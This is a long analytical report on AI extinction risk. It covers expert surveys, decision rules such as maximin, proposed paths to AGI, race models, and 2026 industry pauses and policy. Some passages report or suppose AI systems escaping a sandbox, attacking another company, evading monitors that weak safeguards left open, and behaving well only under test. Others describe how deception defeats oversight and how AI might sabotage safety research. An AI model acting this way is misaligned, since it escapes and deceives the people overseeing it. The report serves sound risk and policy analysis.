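AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what this report means by existential catastrophe. The results it published in September 2026 come from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The political writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the researchers put the risk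 at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy).

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

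These 10% figures don't mean the same thing. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about everyone dying within ten years, which makes their figures more alarming than the survey's median, because the survey question has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but catastrophic outcomes included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

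All of these numbers measure how strongly people believe something. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, and worried people might have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in the 2023 survey, the invitation didn't mention risk and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't inflate the median, but it also suggests that many of the answers were quick guesses.

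Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey in 2023. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction.

A regulator also needs to know the risk of each option, which these survey numbers don't measure. A researcher might answer 5% because he expects governments to step in before anyone builds something dangerous. A government that cited his 5% as a reason not to step in would be misusing his answer. A reader's comment on Hanania's post makes a similar point about optimistic forecasts in general.

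### Averaging the experts

A simple argument for averaging is that if three experts say 1%, 10% and 25%, and each is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average, 12%.

But the experts may not be equally likely to be right, and there are other ways to average their estimates. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 6.7% for the same three experts. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the ordinary average is about 50% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 24%, if LeCun's estimate is treated as exactly 0.01%. Both men would say that both results are badly wrong.

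Experts also influence one another, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, so the models shouldn't count as 241 more experts. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to researchers who have read the same few essays.

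One could give more weight to people with good track records. Superforecasters have the best record in predicting world events, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' views on when AGI will arrive. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on whether AGI will kill people, which is a different question and one on which nobody has a track record.

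### Numbers without a pathway

An essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to the whole discussion of "p(doom)", a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its two writers, who have long defended technology against environmentalist predictions of disaster, argue that people should examine how a catastrophe could happen and the assumptions behind each estimate. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the useful precautions are less sweeping than either side believes.

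A single number is a poor guide to which precautions to take. Suppose two experts both put the total risk at 10%. The first sees an 8% risk from engineered viruses and a 2% risk from AI escaping control, while the second sees 2% from viruses and 8% from AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would remove much of the risk the first expert sees but little of the risk the second sees. Experts who say how the harm would happen also give critics something to test. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where she says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

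AI Impacts replies that guessing is unavoidable because every policy is already a bet on the future. Where good models don't exist, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good reply about whether to launch. If the break-even risk is 9%, a developer who launches to maximise expected benefit is acting as if the risk is below 9%, and we can ask why she thinks so. But her decision implies only that upper limit, and it implies nothing about the risk if she follows a rule that doesn't compare expected benefits, such as one that uses no probabilities.

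### Three options and a score

To compare the rules, suppose a government can build AGI now, delay it for ten years of safety research, or never build it. An existential catastrophe scores 0 and a successful launch now scores 100. A successful launch after the delay scores 99, because some benefits come late, and never building AGI scores 90. We also assume the delay removes four-fifths of the risk.

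If *x* is the risk of launching now, the expected scores are 100 × (1 − *x*) for building now, 99 × (1 − *x*/5) for delaying, and 90 for not building. The table uses the survey's quartiles for *x*.

| Option | Worst result | Expected score at 1% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 99 | 90 | 75 |
| Delay | 0 | 98.8 | 97 | 94 |
| Do not build | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The scores are as debatable as the probabilities. Never building AGI would score less than 3 on Bostrom's person-affecting figures, because people would live another 40 years instead of 1,400.

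With these scores, delay has the highest expected value at any risk between about 1.2% and 45%. The survey's mean, its median and the geometric figure of 6.7% all lie within that range, so the method of averaging doesn't change the result.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. The worst result is 0 for building now or after a delay and 90 for not building, so maximin favours not building. It would still do so if the risk were one in a billion, or if life without AGI scored only 1.

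Harsanyi thought this made the rule absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should keep the dull job.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees that maximin is a bad general rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from John Rawls under which it is reasonable:

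- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic threats.

The New Yorker's case fails the first two conditions, because she knows that flying is very safe and she badly wants the better job. AGI clearly meets the third. It nearly meets the first, although we could know that the risk isn't one in a billion even if nobody knows how to estimate it.

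Whether extinction is a realistic threat depends on how AI could cause it, so the Breakthrough objection matters here too. One proposed route is that an AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that this was easy to imagine with a much smarter system. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making such a virus takes so many exact steps that the attempt would more likely fail. A regulator can call the threat realistic without deciding who is right about the odds, but she needs more than a scenario that nobody can rule out.

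The second condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who scores life without AGI at 90 may not care much about the last ten points, but a man with terminal cancer cares about them a great deal, and Bostrom's figures imply that nearly everyone should. Gardiner's conditions therefore support maximin for people already content with a future without AGI, but give others little reason to accept it.

### When every option has a worst case

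The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because regulation, delay and inaction all carry risks. If humanity never builds AGI, an engineered pandemic that AGI could have stopped might kill everyone. If a careful developer delays, a careless rival might launch first. The worst result of each of the three options is 0, so maximin can't choose between them.

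This is a sound objection to maximin and to any rule that demands precautions against every conceivable catastrophe, but it doesn't refute precaution in general. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a more careful version, in which precautions should be proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is. Steel explains proportionality through two requirements. Consistency means the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that, among precautions that pass this test, those with smaller drawbacks should be preferred.

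If the principle applies to every option with a conceivable route to extinction, it rules out all three options and fails the consistency test. A regulator could instead apply it only where incidents or experiments have already demonstrated part of the route. The principle would then apply to an immediate launch, because OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a sandbox and attacked another company, but it might not apply to a delay that developers use to fix this weakness. Delaying is then more efficient than never building, because it loses 1 point rather than 10.

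If a regulator matches precaution to evidence, the evidence may come too late. A system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would produce no alarming incidents before its launch, and the regulator would relax precautions that were still needed. Steel's approach works best if the regulator asks developers to look hard for evidence of danger and doesn't assume a system is safe because none has turned up.

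Another answer to Sunstein is to compare each option's total risk. Suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a successful AGI would end it, and launching today carries a 10% risk. The total risk is then 10% for building now, about 3% for delaying ten years (including 1 percentage point from the wait), and about 4% over 40 years for never building, with more after that. Delay is the most cautious option, so precaution doesn't rule out every choice. But if launching today carried only a 1% risk, building now would be slightly more cautious than waiting. Breaking maximin's ties this way therefore brings back the argument about probabilities that maximin seemed to avoid.

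### Irreversible losses and miracles

Delaying AGI also lets a government launch it or give it up later, whereas building it now risks a catastrophe after which the government could do neither. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when people face an irreversible loss and don't know how likely it is, they should be willing to give up some benefit to keep their options open. In the example, at a 10% risk, delaying would be worth losing up to about 8 points of benefit.

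Sunstein recognises that precautions can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients while AGI is delayed. Those deaths are a fair reason to limit the delay, but a failed launch would take away everyone's options, including the patients'.

Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but allows that it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to very bad outcomes. He also warns about applying it to technologies that might bring "miracles", meaning extraordinary benefits of low or unknown probability. AGI could bring extreme versions of both. If not knowing the odds is a reason to take extinction seriously, it is also a reason to take a cure for ageing seriously, but maximin considers only extinction. Still, extinction is permanent, whereas a government that passes up a miracle can usually try for it later.

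### Repeated exposure to ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues make a different case for precaution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. Someone who keeps taking even a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, so they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for such risks. Their principle covers only harm that could be irreversible and spread through a whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not to ordinary nuclear power stations, whose accidents they regard as local. This restriction avoids most of the paralysis that worries Sunstein.

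The transition to AGI might happen only once, in which case a 1% risk stays at 1%. Taleb and colleagues answer that anyone who accepts one "one-off" risk because it is small will find the next one just as reasonable, and so will accept a series of them. This is a good description of how AI companies work now, since each launches one system after another.

The argument from repeated exposure fails if a successful AGI would end the series of risks, for example by preventing careless launches and lowering the background risk. The argument would then also count against never building AGI, because people would stay exposed to the background risk. Repeated exposure is therefore a strong objection to a race with many launches but a weak one to a single launch that really would be the last.

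### Ranges of probabilities

A regulator who trusts no single estimate can use a range of probabilities. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for this. She finds each option's lowest expected score across the range, then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. If the range is 1% to 25%, the lowest scores are 75 for building now, 94 for delaying and 90 for not building, so under this rule she would delay.

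Unlike plain maximin, this rule accounts for how likely the worst case is, but its result depends on where the range ends. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of researchers gave answers from 0% to 70%, as Kauk notes. At 70%, delaying scores only 85, and never building ranks highest. Deciding which experts are too extreme to count therefore largely determines which option the rule selects.

Minimax regret, a rule associated with Savage, is less sensitive to the most pessimistic estimates. Regret is the gap between the chosen option's score and the best score available at a given probability, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Over the range from 0% to 70%, the largest regret is 60 points for building now, 10 for not building, and about 5 for delaying, so the regulator should delay even with the wider range. The rule counts lost benefits as well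 as disasters, which is fairer to the man with cancer. However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change how the rule ranks the others.

### When 2% and 17% lead to the same choice

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. Another commenter on Hanania's post argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the chance far smaller. The example supports this, because delaying scores higher than building now at both estimates. At 2%, delaying scores 98.6 and building now scores 98. At 17%, delaying scores 95.6, not building 90 and building now 83.

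The ministers might disagree on how much to spend. Removing a 17% risk is worth much more than removing a 2% risk, so the second minister could reasonably support much more expensive precautions.

The ministers would also disagree if delay reduced the value of a successful launch further. If a successful launch after the delay scored 95 instead of 99, delaying would beat building now only at risks above about 6%, so the minister who puts the risk at 2% should build now and the one who puts it at 17% should still wait. If delay were impossible, perhaps because no government could enforce it, they would have to choose between building now and never building. They would disagree about that too, because the break-even risk is 10%, which lies between their estimates.

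How much waiting reduces the risk matters just as much. If ten years of research removed only a tenth of the risk, delay would be the best option only at risks between about 9% and 10%. Building now would be best below that range, and never building would be best above it. One minister would then favor building now and the other would favor never building, even though neither has changed her estimate of the risk today.

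AI researchers also seem to disagree about these things. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Yet 51% of those who answered the risk questions gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If both sets of answers represent the same group, many researchers who see a risk of 10% or more don't want to slow down. Some of them may think the benefits justify the risk, and others may doubt that a slower pace would make AGI any safer. A regulator would learn more by asking them how much risk a delay would remove than by asking again for the probability of doom.

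## Testing proposed paths to AGI against the standard

Whether a government should delay AGI depends partly on how people would use the time, and researchers have proposed very different uses. Someone who calls one of these proposals a safe path to AGI could be making any of three claims. The first is that the path is technically possible, meaning that some sequence of decisions would lead to AGI at an acceptable risk. The second is that people could recognise the path before taking it. The third is that the companies and governments involved would be willing to follow it.

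Suppose six ways of training an AGI all pass every known test. One carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and the other five carry 10% each. A safe path is technically possible, but a developer who can't tell the methods apart and picks one at random takes a risk of about 8%. A new test could identify the safe method, but developers might still not use it if it took two years longer than the others.

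A researcher might think there is a 90% chance that a safe method exists, a 50% chance that people would recognise it if it exists, and a 40% chance that they would then use it. She could truthfully tell one audience that a safe path very probably exists, and another that humanity has only an 18% chance of knowingly taking it.

### How the risks of the stages combine

People have to survive every stage of a path. Suppose a company trains an AGI, tests it internally, uses it for research, releases it, and then has it build a successor. If each of these five stages carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of about 0.2% at each stage. If a regulator limited the total to 1 in 10,000, the risk at each stage would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

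This calculation works even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each figure is the risk of that stage given that the earlier ones went well. One risky stage can account for most of the total. If release carries a 5% risk and the other four stages carry 0.1% each, the total is 5.4%, and making those four perfectly safe would only reduce it to 5%.

Being able to stop also lowers the risk. If tests before each of the last four stages revealed half of the coming catastrophes, and the company then stopped, the total risk in the 2% example would fall from 9.6% to 5.8%. The benefit disappears if the company continues despite the results. For any proposed path, we should ask where people could stop, as well as how it works, what it assumes and what evidence supports it.

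### Step-by-step development with safeguards

The leading companies mostly intend to build increasingly capable systems and improve their safeguards as they go. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. To prevent misuse, the company would restrict access to dangerous abilities and stop thieves from copying its models.

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing misalignment is to train systems to pursue the right goals, which requires people to tell good answers from bad ones. This gets harder as systems improve. When the company's AlphaGo program played one unusual move, even Go experts didn't realise how good the move was. The company proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge answers, for example by debating each other. In case training fails, another AI system would monitor the trained system, and reject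 an action or ask for a review when it is unsure. Ordinary computer security should limit the remaining damage.

The plan assumes that training and monitoring rarely fail together. As with OpenAI's four layers of protection, this may be wrong, because a system deceptive enough to pass its training is also more likely to fool the monitor.

A company on this path can stop before any training run, internal use or release. The evidence that the safeguards work is mixed. In Tegmark's oversight games, weaker systems usually failed to supervise much stronger ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected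 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Outside review succeeded in finding these flaws, but it also showed that OpenAI had relied on monitoring that its agents could have evaded.

Companies may also need AI to do much of the safety research, because human researchers might not keep up once AI has accelerated everything else. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines this plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The plan could fail because people can't tell good research from bad, because the AI sabotages the work, or because there isn't enough time. Carlsmith expects research that people can check with experiments to be easier to automate than conceptual research, which they have to judge by argument.

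An AI doing safety research might claim that a new training method halves the rate at which models lie. Researchers can check this on today's models, but they can't directly check whether the method will work on a system far more capable than any that exists, which matters more for AGI. Using AI for safety research also requires a period when AI is good enough to do the research but can't yet overpower the people supervising it. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and companies would shorten it by using the same AI to build more capable systems.

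### AI that predicts and explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. It would generate theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, but it would not act in the world. Scientists could use it in their research. Developers could use it to supervise AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

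A system like this could count as AGI under the definition used here, because explaining and predicting cover a large share of cognitive tasks. Its safety depends on whether training for accurate prediction can avoid producing hidden goals. Today's language models are first trained to predict text, which teaches them to imitate people who have goals. Bengio and colleagues would instead train the system to explain why people write what they do. This is a sensible way to try to avoid hidden goals, but the proposal was a research plan and did not show that a highly capable system trained this way would be free of them.

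People could also turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to make a company richer and carry out the answer. This would remove the chance to stop that people have when they read each answer and decide for themselves what to do.

Using the system to supervise agents would require an extremely strict limit on the risk of each action, because the risks of billions of actions add up. Like guaranteed safe AI, the proposal needs a world model that is accurate in unusual situations.

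### Powerful tools without full AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people can get most of what they want from AI without building AGI. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. Tool AI could be excellent at designing drugs, for example, without being able to run a company or pursue its own plans. Aguirre would use laws and security features built into chips to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while developers of more limited systems could be exempt.

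If tools can provide the main medical benefits, the case for AGI is much weaker. In Jones's model, the break-even risk for AGI falls from 29% to about 4% if narrower AI could double lifespans anyway. But tools may not be able to do this, and companies have strong reasons to go beyond them. Aguirre himself says companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion in yearly output by automating human labour. A tool that always needs a person working with it replaces fewer workers than an autonomous system.

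Aguirre's path stops before developers combine the three properties. He would allow people to go further later, once they had the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely, so his proposal could still lead to AGI after a very long pause. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a few companies or governments could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

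Go programs have far exceeded human ability for years without threatening anyone, which is good evidence that narrow systems can do so. Enforcement is also plausible because only a few companies make specialised AI chips. The case is weaker where it assumes that governments will set these limits and keep them as tools become easier to turn into agents.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that governments could use to prevent this. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable,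 since people take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. If each H100 performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴.

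Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then in five years a training run at the treaty's limit would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms. This research is harder to police than a warehouse full of chips, because researchers can do it with very little equipment. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

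The ban would also have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They acknowledged that the agreement would mean giving up benefits from AI and would create some risk of leaked secrets and authoritarian abuse. They also said the political will for it did not yet exist.

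The ban would begin before any AGI can automate AI research, but it could last decades. About 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years at today's rate, though AGI would not have saved all of them. The proposal is a path to AGI only if researchers can solve alignment during the ban and governments can recognise that they have. Scher and colleagues think the ban is necessary because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. Their argument depends on this claim, because a regulator who could reliably tell safe systems from dangerous ones could license the safe ones instead.

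| Proposal | Most important assumption | Where people could stop | Main evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step development | Oversight keeps up with ability | Before each run, internal use or release | Tests on weaker systems, including failures of containment |
| Scientist AI | Accurate prediction doesn't require goals | Before acting on an answer | Mostly theoretical |
| Tools without AGI | Tools provide enough benefit and remain tools | Before combining autonomy, generality and intelligence | Safe narrow systems, but no binding limits |
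| Prohibition | Governments can enforce the ban and know when to end it | Before AGI | A concentrated chip industry, but no treaty |

### When safeguards make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures for AI may be like chalk given to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for the chalk when she is only four feet up, it would be kinder to refuse, because a better grip won't prevent the fall but will help her climb high enough for it to kill her.

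One argument against some AI safety measures assumes that AI will eventually fail, for example by causing an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the more harm we should expect. By this reasoning, safety measures that delay the failure until the AI is more powerful make the expected outcome worse, so we shouldn't use them. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising a scalpel, because a clean scalpel doesn't keep getting more dangerous.

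Safeguards can increase expected deaths if they allow an AI to become more powerful before it fails. Suppose an AI without safeguards would fail after three years and kill 10,000 people, while one with safeguards would become far more powerful and kill 100 million in its tenth year if the safeguards failed. Even if the safeguards had an 80% chance of preventing that disaster, expected deaths would be 20 million, or 2,000 times as many as in the early failure.

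However, this compares only the first failures. After the early disaster, people might repair the AI, carry on, and suffer the larger disaster in year ten anyway. Let *p* be the chance of the larger disaster with safeguards. Suppose that without them it is certain to happen unless the early disaster leads people to prevent it, which has a chance of *q*. Expected deaths are then

- *p* × 100 million with safeguards
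- 10,000 + (1 − *q*) × 100 million without them.

Refusing the safeguards is better only if *q* is above about 1 − *p*. If the large disaster is certain even with safeguards, a tiny chance of learning enough from the early disaster to prevent it makes refusal better. If the safeguards have an 80% chance of preventing the large disaster, the early one must have more than an 80% chance of preventing it.

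Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first successful attack will then be a larger one. They doubt that AI is like this, because an early AI disaster might prevent later ones. This is possible, but their argument works only if it is likely enough.

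They also consider the optimistic reply that safety can improve faster than danger. They answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety becomes ever harder to achieve, like hitting a shrinking bullseye. Causing damage requires no such precision. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, random fluctuations could eventually put danger ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that *p* is zero, but they don't show that it is close to 1, especially if people eventually stop making AI more powerful.

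Another reply is that people could limit the damage from a failure, as a net would protect the climber in a fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can help, but think the same human weaknesses would undermine them in a large disaster, and no measure can reverse deaths.

The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how people respond to an early failure. It killed nobody, but OpenAI paused some training and improved its security before continuing. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably provoke a much stronger response, though nobody can know whether it would be enough. The argument is most worrying for step-by-step development, because a company uses each successful safeguard to justify building a more powerful system. It is much less worrying for a cap on computing power, which limits how powerful systems become and therefore how much harm a failure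 could do.

### How a race can close a safe path

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which every team can choose a perfectly safe path. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the perfectly safe path is *s* = 1.

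A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. By cutting its safety slightly, a team raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* for each unit cut. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *se*/*μ*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

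*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, they choose full safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, teams choose a safety level of 50% when there are two of them and 20% when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows how enmity and information change the risk when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
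|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. It is usually safer with fewer teams too, but when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger. The race is safest when no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. This is a reason for caution about publishing how close each laboratory is to AGI. But governments need much of the same information to check whether companies are obeying a pause, and the model doesn't include agreements to pause.

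*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry spends more of its resources on speed, which raises the risk if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

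For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, whoever builds it. Otherwise, the winner gains 10. Winning is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average, so all the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if two rivals will build it anyway, a third firm expects −10 if it stays out and about −8.3 if it enters with a one-in-three chance of winning, so it enters. Raising the loss from 20 to 2,000 would not change this choice, because the firm faces the same risk of that loss whether or not it enters.

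*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing, but that well-designed private liability can. In the example, the third firm would stay out if the winner alone had to pay more than 5, perhaps through compulsory insurance. The winner would have to pay before deployment, since nobody could collect the money after extinction.

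In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety can lead its rivals to slow down too. Limiting every firm's resources doesn't always help, because when there are few firms, more resources can make the race safer by letting them spend more on safety. The model therefore supports limiting the number of developers more clearly than limiting their resources. However, a single developer would hold a great deal of power, which is one of the dangers Aguirre wants to avoid.

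*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that, in its calibrated examples, total risk rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five. But in one version of the model, each laboratory may race less hard as more join. The claim that more laboratories increase total risk is therefore better supported than the claim that each one always becomes more reckless.

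### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work on AI models in 2026. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta's acceleration. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October after tightening its security. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests.

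Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of development. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on security. Dozens of engineers who had been improving the models' abilities had moved to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to move. Smaller experiments continued, so the delay would set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

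These pauses show that some restraint is possible despite competition. Anthropic's is particularly good evidence because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it, and the company had gone public only 11 days earlier. But six weeks is about a ninth of the year that Gan's plan calls for spending on safety research. None of these pauses shows what a company would do if waiting meant letting a rival build AGI first.

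Companies may also find it harder to pause later. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), equally advanced firms both pause when their technology is only slightly ahead of what people can handle safely, but race once the gap is large enough. If real companies behave like this, an early agreement is much more likely to work than one made only once there is an emergency.

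### From voluntary promises to law

Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies and for companies and countries to coordinate on a slower pace in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. However, Huamani and Chan (2026) explained in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles.

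On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and a regulator could block models that were too dangerous. For about 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. If each generation took 120 days and work had to wait for the new model, a 60-day rule would cut the pace from three generations a year to two. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models.

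Amodei would also restrict how companies use a new model in the first 14 days after training. During that period, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the model could work on safety and alignment but not on making AI more capable. This would give automated alignment research a head start, though two weeks may be far too short to check the results.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small companies. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to regulators to decide where the frontier begins. Sacks's concern is reasonable, and exempting other companies would address much of it if regulators drew the line well. Bueno de Mesquita also notes that companies may want common rules because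 they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, which would explain why a company asks for limits it won't adopt alone.

A law could also remove the risk that a court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down together as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reported that 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The laboratories had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

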